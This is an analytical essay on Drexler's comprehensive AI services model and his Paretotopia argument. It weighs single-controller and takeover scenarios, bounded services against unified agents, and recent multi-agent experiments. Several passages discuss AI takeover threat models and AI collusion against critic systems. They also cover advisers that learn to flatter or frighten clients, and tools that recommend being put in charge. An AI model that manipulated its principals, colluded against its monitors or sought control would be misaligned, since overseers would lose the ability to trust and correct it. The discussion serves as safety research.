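# Comprehensive AI Services and Paretotopian Abundance as a Case for Distributed Power

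## The proposal, its author and the terms it uses

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute between 2016 and 2019. In this model, general intelligence is a range of separate services, including the development of new ones, and no single machine has to contain it all. Drexler combines the model with the political claim that AI could make the world so rich that rival powers would each do better by sharing the gains than by fighting for all of them. He calls the futures that would then be possible "Paretotopia". Both ideas bear on a central question in AI strategy, which is whether some state, company or machine must end up in control of advanced AI, and through it of everyone else, or whether several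 rival powers can all come through the transition secure and rich.

### The case for a single controller

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Drexler's colleague at the institute, had already used the term "singleton" for the outcome in which one power prevails. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A national government is a small-scale version, since people inside its borders trade, quarrel and vote, but no town can raise an army against the next one. The term also covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules almost unnoticed, and even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces on everybody else. Drexler argues against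 the narrower case of a single controller, meaning one state, company, coalition or AI system that can decide the world's course alone.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He extends a trend in which social organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to hold together. He thinks a singleton could stop an arms race, or a scramble for space that burns up the resources at stake, where many independent powers might fail. But he also warns that everyone would depend on one system. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people something better, whereas a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this.

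The quickest way to get a single controller is through a decisive strategic advantage, which the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. This superiority is relative, since a weapon that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom discusses the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ben Walker retells the case in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. John von Neumann and, at times, Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Baruch plan of 1946 would instead have placed atomic weapons under a United Nations agency, but it collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him.

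Walker, following Bostrom, explains why the United States held back from a first strike in the 1940s and why a superintelligent machine might not. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Movements that try to dominate others tend to split from within, and a first strike would have killed enormous numbers of people. A machine might not be averse to risk or divided into factions, and it might be able to disarm its rivals without bloodshed. Drexler's argument relies heavily on aversion to risk, because it assumes that decision-makers would rather keep a fortune than gamble it.

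Single controllers still appear in current scenarios. According to the writer James Pethokoukis's summary, the AI Futures Project's account of a race between the United States and China ends either with a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone or with a committee drawn from an American company and the government controlling superintelligence.

### Drexler's answer

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk, Drexler calls a task performed by an AI system a service when the system does it "in bounded time with bounded resources". Translating a letter is a service because the job ends when the translation is done, however much the translator knows about other subjects. Drexler defines an agent, loosely as he admits, as a goal-directed system that does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, but it also provides a service, since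 its task ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler expects many useful agents, but he thinks the world can do without the unified agent, a single system that pursues open-ended goals of its own across many tasks over time. A founder who wants a firm to grow forever is closer to a unified agent than the car is.

On this view, generality is a property of the whole collection of services. Research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate one by one, and a collection that includes the development of new services can eventually cover whatever a client needs.

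In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report that shares the talk's title, Drexler (2019) uses this picture to answer Bostrom on decisive advantage. Bostrom defined "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking, strategic planning and economic production, so that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards but can be held by many agents at once. If every large power has superhuman hackers and planners, none has a superpower in Bostrom's sense. A decisive advantage is therefore a gap between contenders, which superintelligence need not produce. Drexler grants that it could, because AI applied to AI research might put the leader of a race far ahead of the runner-up.

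He is no more hopeful about the friendliest kind of single controller, an AI that takes charge and optimises the future for human values. He argues that nobody could define those values in a way most people would accept, or build a system that others would trust with the job. An attempt to take control would also invite pre-emptive opposition from powerful states.

The argument about wealth builds on the economic idea of a Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. This is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, as when two nurses swap shifts and each prefers the new one. Paretotopia differs in that almost everyone must gain a great deal, but a few may lose. In his other talk of 2018, on "Paretotopian goal alignment", Drexler pictured a world in which the billionaires stay on top and build starships while the poor "only have orbital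 spacecraft". If resources grew a thousandfold, he argued, a power with a reasonable share would be nearly as well off as one that had taken everything, and trying to take everything would carry a risk of losing.

Drexler concedes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of January 2026, that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". Rich rivals can still face a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke an arms race. In a milder form of this, one family buys a heavier car for protection, which makes the neighbours' small car more dangerous to ride in, so the neighbours buy heavier cars too. Drexler proposes to avoid the dilemma by combining defensive stability with structured transparency. Under defensive stability, each side can protect itself without being able to overpower the others. Structured transparency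 reveals agreed facts, such as compliance with a limit on weapons, and keeps other information secret.

Another obstacle is what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem, in which an agreement would benefit both sides but one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. For example, a householder wants the discount a builder offers for full payment in advance, but suspects that the builder will turn to other jobs once paid. Two powers that agree to share the proceeds of AI face much the same problem if one of them will be far stronger by the time the proceeds arrive.

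### How the two arguments came together

The model of services and the argument about abundance have partly separate histories. Around 1990, Drexler discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky urged him to write the ideas up, but Drexler says he put it off for more than 25 years. Between December 2016 and November 2018, he released a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety, and he presented the material at OpenAI and DeepMind.

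Both 2018 talks took place at EA Global in London. In the talk on superintelligence, Drexler covered services and agents. Abundance came up only in the discussion, when someone asked whether a state could use AI services to take over the world. The talk on goal alignment briefly described services, then turned to resources, shares and security.

The Future of Humanity Institute published the collected documents in 2019 as a technical report, which is overwhelmingly about AI design. Its forty numbered sections range from reinforcement learning to the computing power of the human brain, and none is about abundance or how to divide it. The closest is a section on whether a well-prepared world could live alongside hostile superintelligent systems. There Drexler mentions "literally astronomical" resources, but as a means of building defences. He leaves open how the interests of "powerful, risk-averse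 actors" might align.

In 2023 he reassessed the report in light of large language models. He thought its abstract picture had held up well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and instead one general technology was providing many services. This suggested to him that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

From 2024, Drexler took up the strategic questions at length in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. He published an essay on structured transparency in July 2024 and one on the abundance argument in August. In May 2025 he wrote about arms races and about "coercive cooperation", the use of strategic pressure to push rivals past the obstacles to a bargain that would benefit them. Drexler writes in his introduction to the series that he covers abundance, verification and security together because doing so reveals strategic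 opportunities that piecemeal analysis obscures. The 2026 synthesis condensed twenty-seven essays into a single framework. In it, Drexler discloses that the AI model Claude picked out and summarised the conceptual core, and that he steered the drafts and edited the result.

### The argument as seven premises

Drexler calls his method conditional analysis. He assumes a good outcome and works backward to what it would require. He does not present the case for a world of several secure and wealthy powers as a numbered proof, but it can be written as one with seven premises.

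1. General capability can come from bounded services.
2. The provision of those services need not fall into one hand.
3. Abundance will be vast and will come within decision-makers' horizons.
4. A large assured share then beats a gamble for everything.
5. Rivals can reach and keep an agreement before the abundance arrives.
6. Verifiable defence can give security without dominance.
7. The surplus lasts.

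Drexler asserts premise 1 more plainly than the others, and he spends most of the 2019 report defending it. He also asserts premise 4, with qualifications. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he assumes logarithmic utility (each doubling of resources adds the same benefit), greatly expanded gains, and one large move instead of a series of small steps. Even on those assumptions, he claims only that abundance can weaken the incentive for existential gambles; competition would continue.

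Drexler does not assert premise 2. When he wrote the report, many independent groups were working at the frontier of AI. He thought automated research was compatible with this continuing, but equally compatible with strong centralisation, since fast progress built on proprietary tools could leave one group far ahead. He expected AI capability to be spread across a great many systems, with no single one holding most of it, but one company could own them all. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, lists economic concentration among the topics Drexler says little about. The argument still needs the premise, because if one company or state supplied the services on which all the others depended, the others would have little to bargain with.

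Premise 3 makes claims about the size of the abundance and its timing, and Drexler is firmer about the size. In the goal-alignment talk, he noted that his reasoning depends on a decision horizon long enough to span the whole expansion, which he called historically new. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, his August 2024 essay, adds that the incentives change "provided that these prospects and their implications are understood in advance". He expects events to discredit the assumptions behind business as usual at some point, but he gives no date.

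On premise 5, Drexler claims only that cooperation is possible. He writes in the synthesis that it will not come automatically, but that analysts can prepare plans while official policy remains competitive, and that leaders who never commissioned those plans can adopt them when the old consensus breaks down. This explains how rivals might reach an agreement, but whether they could keep it depends largely on premise 6. Both the defences and the abundance are to come from what Drexler calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, build, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and at scale. Rivals would therefore have to refrain from attacking each other in the period before either has arrived.

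Drexler asserts that defence of this kind is feasible, though he admits that his 2019 sketch of it raises more questions than he can explore there. In the sketch, security services that he describes as impartial carry out continuous physical surveillance and, if necessary, limit the physical resources of untrustworthy actors. A worldwide service with those powers would look much like the mildest of Bostrom's singletons, the machine that only enforces background rules. Power would count as distributed only if several independent parties ran the defences, or could at least check whoever did.

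The argument needs premise 7, which Drexler barely addresses. He wants stable outcomes, but neither the goal-alignment talk nor the 2026 synthesis contains an argument that the surplus would survive continued growth in the number of people or AI systems with a claim on it. In 2005, Bostrom gave a related worry as one reason for wanting a singleton. He wrote that evolutionary pressures can lead to terrible outcomes, and he thought a single agency at the top could deliberately change what those pressures favour.

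## Conceptual arguments over whether general AI needs a unified agent

Drexler argues for the first premise, that general capability can come from bounded services, in response to an older picture of superintelligence. In that picture, a machine learns to improve its own design, quickly surpasses human ability and then acts in the world on its own goals. The same machine does the improving, holds the knowledge and takes the actions. Drexler thinks developers can separate these jobs and usually have good engineering reasons to do so.

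### Recursive improvement without a self-improving machine

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) condensed the argument into a chain of questions and answers. He described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate" and said that automating them improves the technology that does the automating.

The 2019 report sets out the middle of this chain as a syllogism. Suppose that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks. Therefore advances in AI will automate and speed up those parts as well. The conclusion follows from the supposition, which Drexler thought fairly uncontroversial. In his 2018 talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that the laborious job of choosing hyperparameters, the settings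 that developers fix before training starts, would need human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed software doing it better than people.

Improvement of this kind is recursive, since better tools help make better tools, but no machine has to rewrite itself. A machine shop can use its lathes to cut parts for more accurate lathes without any lathe altering its own gears. In AI research, one system might search for better network designs while others prepare training data or test the results, and none of them needs to be good at everything.

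Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he can already solve hard problems. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new memories, we would still call him intelligent. People learn and perform with the same brain, but software developers can separate the two. A maker of self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it out as a fixed program. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no individual car has to learn anything.

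Because the collection can develop any service it lacks, being "comprehensive" amounts to being "general". Drexler concludes that anyone who thinks a unified agent could offer more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or doubts that it is feasible. The point about misunderstanding is true by definition. The doubt about feasibility is more interesting, because we cannot learn from a definition how well bounded parts will fit together or how hard it will be to join them.

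### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

Translation is Drexler's main example of a narrow task that benefits from broad knowledge. Knowing chemistry helps someone translate a chemistry textbook, and translating a novel takes some understanding of why people lie to each other. The ideal translator might know nearly everything, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and puts out another.

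Google's translation research of 2016 and 2017 gave Drexler some evidence for his view. A single network handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the model for one pair, and its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Inside the network, sentences with the same meaning clustered together whatever language they came from. The system had acquired something like knowledge of meaning, but used it only to translate. The training examples and scoring kept it to this task without a formal definition of translation. But translation is an easy case, because it takes seconds and only produces text. Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks resemble it.

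The usual reason for expecting trouble from a very capable system is instrumental convergence, as Bostrom calls it. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will probably get more of it by staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming smarter, so agents with very different goals should all pursue these subgoals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has limited reach. If a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, its goal can be to translate one paragraph by a deadline, and a system with that goal gains nothing from acquiring large-scale resources such as a power station.

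An AI system's task needs limits on time and resources as well as subject. Drexler credits Minsky with the example of a machine told to play the best possible game of chess, which might convert every resource it could reach into chess-playing hardware. A bounded version of the task would be "find the best move you can in three minutes on this computer". Optimisation then works in the user's favour, because developers who reward speed and economy will train away any computing that the system spends on other matters, including plans for world domination.

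Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times in the months before the report came out, pressed this point in the debate that followed. He argued that a service that could do its bounded task better by seizing extra resources is either dangerous, because it would seize them, or not really maximising anything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written a summary of Drexler's report, answered that it would seize them, but that the hope is it could not seize a great deal and put it to use within the time allowed. That hope is reasonable for a three-minute chess move but poor for a ten-year construction project, which leaves time to acquire land, money and political allies and benefit from them. The safety of bounded tasks therefore depends on whether people can divide long jobs into short ones.

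Theorists also expected unified agents because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Some people inferred that any sufficiently competent system, or system of systems, must end up as a single maximiser. Drexler replies that the conditions are easy to meet. A machine that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it can't contradict itself. Shah made much the same point when he said that, taken literally, all behaviour maximises some function. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish simple tools, such as pocket calculators, from agents that seek power.

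Rationality does not make a group of agents into a single agent. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and even rational agents often reach results that suit none of them. Drexler also argues that a client dealing with a group can choose between one member and that member's competitor. Treating the group as a single agent ignores this choice.

### Opposed components and human decisions

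Even so, a collection of very capable systems might collude against its users. Drexler would prevent this by having several systems propose answers to a question and several others look for faults in them, so that a deception succeeds only if every critic lets it pass. He expects collusion to be easiest among a few similar actors who interact repeatedly and can observe one another. Developers can instead use many components that have different training and objectives, keep no memory between problems, and know little of the wider situation.

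The strength of this defence depends on how different the critics are. If ten critics each miss a certain deception half the time, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases when their errors are independent. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will miss it half the time, which is no better than using one critic. Drexler expected variety to arise naturally because developers who want good answers have reason to build competing systems. That was easier to expect in 2019, before a few general models supplied so many services, although he has since pointed out that training and prompting can make copies of one model differ.

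Drexler also has to explain why people would not hand their decisions over to AI. He thinks they will in some settings, such as missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed matters and whoever keeps a person in the loop may lose. He argues that strategy is different because the stakes are higher and there is usually more time. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so a leader gives up little by choosing among them. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority both for this reason and because they want to keep it.

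An adviser can take over a decision by manipulating the person who makes it. Drexler would prevent this by changing how developers score advice. Let V be the expected value of a plan if the client follows it, and P the probability that the client does. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, an adviser trained to get results will maximise P × V. A plan worth 100 with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 40, while a plan worth 60 with a 90% chance scores 54. The adviser therefore recommends the worse plan, and it can raise its score further by learning to flatter or frighten the client. If developers instead score the adviser on V alone, persuasion does not raise its score. Drexler admits that the market may work against this, since advisers that please their clients will sell.

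Honest scoring does not solve one problem that *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, raised about AI systems that only make plans. The best plan uses the client's resources as effectively as possible, and the most effective of these may be the AI itself. The AI could then truthfully recommend that the client put it in charge, without wishing to manipulate anyone. Scoring on V would even favour that plan if V were high. Only a critic, or a client who values keeping control for its own sake, would oppose it.

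### A spacecraft by division of labour

Drexler describes engineering design in more detail than any other large task. That description and his writing elsewhere on critics, human choice and independent review together divide a project into proposing, choosing, executing and reviewing. Suppose a space agency wants a craft that can carry ten tonnes of cargo to lunar orbit.

To propose a design, one service first talks with the agency's engineers, looks at their sketches and asks what they have left out. Another turns the result into formal specifications. Design services then generate candidates, simulate them, score them against the specifications and store useful pieces in a library for later projects. Rival design services work on the same brief, and critics look for flaws in their designs, such as a fuel valve that sticks in the cold.

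The agency's director chooses the design. She might see one that is cheap but somewhat risky, another that is safer but two years slower, and a third that costs more but could later carry passengers. Each is better than the others in some respect, because the services have already discarded any design that another beats on every count. She can pick one without writing down a formula for how much a year's delay is worth.

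A further set of services handles execution by ordering parts, running machine tools and steering the craft. Each has a budget and a point at which its job ends. The docking system plans and reacts, so it is an agent in Drexler's sense, but it has nothing to do once the craft has docked. Testers who took no part in the design handle the review. They examine the craft before launch, monitor it in flight and report faults to the developers of the design services, who issue new versions.

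None of these components has the job of improving itself or steering the world toward a preferred state. Drexler argues that a unified agent would have to do all the same work internally, and that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". The division of labour looks natural because human engineers already organise design in much the same way.

But a project like this takes years, during which suppliers go bankrupt, the budget shrinks and somebody invents a better engine. In Drexler's account, the director revises the plan with her advisers as circumstances change. His critics wonder how long she could compete with a rival who gives the whole project to a single AI agent.

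### Whether unified agents would win anyway

Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. A system that could assemble the right services for any task would need a broad understanding of the world, and for some tasks it would have to plan over very long periods. Ngo compared such a system to a chief executive, whose job has almost no natural boundary and might include entering a new country, lobbying a government or dealing with a hurricane that has just hit the factory.

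Shah replied that the combining system could itself consist of bounded services, and that translation had already shown that broad understanding was compatible with bounded tasks. He recognised that the disagreement then became one about how well such a decomposition would compete. He also thought the techniques of the time favoured Drexler, since they all produced systems that optimised over limited periods and nobody knew how to train one to plan over very long periods.

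Ngo and Shah also disagreed about which precedent to trust. Ngo observed that humans, the only general intelligence we know of, are individuals with open-ended goals. Shah preferred the history of technology, in which people have tended to build complicated things by joining parts they understand. Ngo answered that no past technology could do every human task, so the history of technology contains no real precedent. I find neither precedent strong enough to settle much.

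An older objection, based on competition, comes from Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against "tool AI", meaning systems that only supply information and leave every action to people. One of its arguments is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast machines can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/h. If a human overseer causes half the delay at a trading firm, faster machines can at most double its trading speed. Users also want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather be at her destination than have good directions to it.

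The other argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. A medical trial that adapts as results come in often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would. Likewise, an AI system that chooses its own data and decides how long to think about each problem should learn more from less data and computation. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, which makes it perform as well as the tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

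Much of this is compatible with Drexler's position, because he does not object to agents with bounded tasks. A service that runs an adaptive trial takes actions, but its job ends with the trial. Shah noted that separate services could improve how other systems think. Drexler can accept even the proof, since comprehensive services include supplying an agent and can therefore match whatever the agent does. The proof also compares only performance, while a buyer may care about risk.

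The argument from speed is harder to answer. Drexler says strategic decisions leave time for human choice, but how much time depends on how fast rivals act, and their AI systems will speed them up too. People may also lose the ability to judge the options they are given. Gwern describes how human players in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, went from choosing most moves to picking among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games. Shah thought a person could check an AI adviser's plans without much delay, as he checks that Google Maps is not sending him down a closed road. In reply, Ngo compared such a person to a board of directors and the AI to a chief executive, whom the board can dismiss but who runs the company.

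### Agents that emerge and agents that people assemble

A system of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler partly agrees. He expects AI services as a whole to show what he calls tropisms, after the way plants grow toward light. Useful software survives, competition improves it, and services that people value attract resources. The same things already happen in the world economy, and he thinks it would be a mistake to say the economy has a will. Shah distinguished systems by how they are developed. He was concerned about an integrated system whose parts had all been trained together to pursue one long-term goal. Services trained separately for separate tasks would not fit that description, even if they worked together closely.

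Comparing AI services to a company supports Drexler's case less well than comparing them to the economy. A company's clerks and drivers have bounded jobs, yet the company may still spend decades buying up its competitors. Drexler acknowledges that organisations can be drawn to the same subgoals as Bostrom's agents, and calls for further study of how groups of services might develop agent-like behaviour.

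Somebody could also build a unified agent on purpose. A reader of Shah's summary asked why one could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet. Drexler writes in his report that services would lower the barriers to building such agents, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build the agents unless someone actively prevents it. His example of a hard case is a system that tries to make as much money as it can.

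Drexler replied that if capable services came first, the world would already have superhuman advisers and security systems when the first dangerous agent appeared. Whether such a defence is feasible is a question for engineering and arms control. Ngo doubted that the world would coordinate well enough to use these services. He added that if unified agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the larger threat once the chance of somebody building them exceeds one in ten. Another participant worried that harmful services would arrive before protective ones, because a narrow problem-solver may be enough to do serious harm, while protecting people from manipulation may take broad judgement.

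### Possible, competitive and likely

The blogger Scott Alexander remarked in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* that the report's claims "start sounding the same after a while". Three of them are easy to confuse: that general services are possible, that they can compete with unified agents, and that people will build them instead.

The claim that general AI is possible without a unified agent has the best support. The syllogism about research is valid, the translation example shows that a system's knowledge can be broader than its purpose, and no theorem proves that a collection of services must become a single maximiser. Human organisations also do things that no individual could, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because their parts are people, each a general agent who can notice when the plan has stopped making sense.

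Whether services can compete with a unified agent depends on costs, and conceptual arguments can only help identify which evidence to look for. Drexler pointed to the advantages of parts that developers can test and reuse. He also doubted that anyone could train one system to do everything, because he could not see what single objective would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. Predicting text turned out to teach systems a great deal of organic chemistry and ancient Greek, and in 2023 he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument. Ngo's point about long projects remains open. If systems trained as a whole kept beating well-organised collections of services as tasks grew longer, that would count heavily against Drexler.

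People do not always build the safest thing that works, so even if services could compete with unified agents, people might still build both. Drexler described his model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part would be unnecessary if services were bound to prevail. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent opposing view from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies are building agents because their customers want them. Curiosity and the hope of income from a system left to run unattended might be enough to produce unified agents alongside services.

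Drexler's political argument requires services to be competitive with unified agents, not just possible. Rival powers will be content with bounded services only if they do not expect to lose to someone who uses a unified agent. The argument can still hold if some unified agents appear, provided that the surrounding services are strong enough to contain them.

### From no unified agent to no single controller

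Even if Drexler is right on all three counts and the world's AI consists entirely of bounded services, one person or state could still control all of them. The case against unified agents is about what AI systems would do on their own, not about who gives them their tasks.

Drexler is aware of this. He expects human organisations that use AI services to pursue resources and power "hotly", even when the services themselves do not. When the questioner at his 2018 talk asked whether a state could take over the world with services alone, Drexler pointed out that services include strategic planning and the execution of plans, and answered, "Maybe so." He thought trying this would be very risky in a world where other powers had comparable technology. That answer is sensible if other powers do have such technology, but it assumes the distributed outcome that the larger argument is supposed to establish.

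Some features that make services safe would also help someone trying to seize power. Past rulers have had to rely on officers and officials who could refuse an order, leak a plan or join a rival faction. A service with no ambitions of its own does none of these things unless somebody has designed it to. Setting components against one another would not stop a seizure of power either if they all worked for the same client. The critics in Drexler's scheme would check the client's plan for flaws as thoroughly as any other plan, which would improve it.

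## What deployed AI systems show about services and agents

Drexler's 2019 report predicted that developers would train AI systems, stop training them, and then combine them into larger services in which broadly capable systems coordinated narrower ones. He pictured most of the components as specialists. By 2023 he had come to expect the most versatile services to work out what people wanted and direct other models to do it.

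In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he claims that AI has kept moving this way. He says that compound systems, which join several models and tools, "have become dominant", and that orchestration, the work of dividing a job among them, has become central. He thinks the workflows the industry calls "agentic" mostly organise work on set tasks. In support, he quotes a February 2024 remark by Berkeley AI researchers that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. The remark was almost two years old when he used it, and studies from 2025 and 2026 allow a closer test of his claims.

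### Frozen models and compound systems

Drexler's separation of learning from performance matches how companies usually release language models. They train a model, then fix its parameters and run many copies of it.

The software around the models also looks much as he describes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes agents that search for documents, run code and call on sub-agents, and notes that some are already tightly coordinated teams. Two shared standards, Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, help agents find and use tools and one another's skills.

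But a system can persist even if the model inside it is frozen. A program that writes notes in the evening and reads them in the morning can follow a plan for weeks without changing any of the model's parameters, much as a person who forms no new memories could run a long errand from a notebook. Freezing the parameters makes a model easier to test before release, but it does not limit how long the system built on it keeps working.

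### Teams of agents and single agents

Bounded components can compete with a unified agent only if dividing a job among them does not hurt performance too much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, tested one agent against four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same.

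On financial analysis, a team of several agents under a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while others followed the news or looked at operations. In a game where the player crafts objects step by step, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.568, and the worst team scored 0.170. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that they could all see. Across all tasks and teams, using a team lowered scores by only 0.3% on average, because very large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

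Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern holds, people will have less reason to use teams as models improve. But it is less certain than the 45% figure suggests, because the statistical term behind it is no longer significant after the researchers correct for related observations.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, take from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that members of a team pass to each other. If the team produces M from C alone, then

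I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, a summary cannot hold more information about the answer than the document it summarises. The inequality leaves two openings for teams. Real models use long contexts badly, so a single agent in effect works from a degraded version of C, and the inequality does not rank that version against M. It also doesn't apply to workers who fetch documents that were never in C, which is roughly what the financial analysts did.

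Tran and Kiela then tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that required several facts in sequence, giving each the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text that a model produces while reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

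Teams of AI agents also did badly in customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 conversations in which an AI model played an airline, retail or telecoms customer. The team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. It did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of a model with a type of business, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. Without a limit on computing, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens. The design partly explains the results, because the orchestrator planned without seeing the tools' specifications. About three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written.

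These experiments support the case for a unified agent less directly than they may appear to, because the single agents in them had a set task, a budget and a stopping point, which made them services in Drexler's sense. The results are evidence against the idea that developers can keep splitting a task into smaller bounded parts without any loss. The loss was greatest in step-by-step planning, which is the kind of work Ngo's objection to the services model concerned, though over much longer periods.

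The evidence on mutual checking is mixed too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, unchecked teams made errors 17.2 times worse than a single agent did, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work made them 4.4 times worse. Checking therefore limited the damage but did not bring errors down to a single agent's level. Yang and Shi's team of agents did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though its policy adviser could not veto them. Yang and Shi also built each team from one model, so their result is little evidence about the critics with different training that Drexler recommends.

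### Specialised and general models

The tasks Kim and colleagues chose illustrate how far general models have replaced specialised ones. The same few models searched the web, analysed companies, planned moves in a game, did office work and repaired software, where in 2019 one would have expected a separate system for each task.

There is dispute, most openly in medicine, over whether a specialised AI system still outperforms general models in its own field. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 practising physicians compare unlabelled answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points on accuracy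 and 39 on source quality. However, OpenEvidence conducted the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it emailed completed the evaluation.

Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had just found the opposite. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they tested OpenEvidence and a second clinical tool against three general models on 500 benchmark questions and 100 real clinical ones, and the general models did better. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that there was an undisclosed conflict of interest and that the general models had been trained on the benchmark answers. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU team took its real questions from an institution's own ChatGPT service. Each kind of model therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask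 that kind of model, which may explain a good part of the disagreement.

Other medical comparisons are just as mixed. On *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built on clinical text, most medical language models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on older models. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that, among models that also read images, the specialists' advantage varied with the field and the model family. But MedGemma, a small medical model, beat much larger general models on medical images. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, its smallest version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive competitor.

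A cost difference that large could keep specialist systems in use wherever a general model is only slightly better. But these specialists are typically general models with further training, plus instructions and sources for a particular field. People do want many specialised roles, as Drexler predicted, but he was wrong to expect a different kind of system behind each one. As a result, there is less of the variety that his defence against collusion depends on.

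### General intelligence as a patchwork

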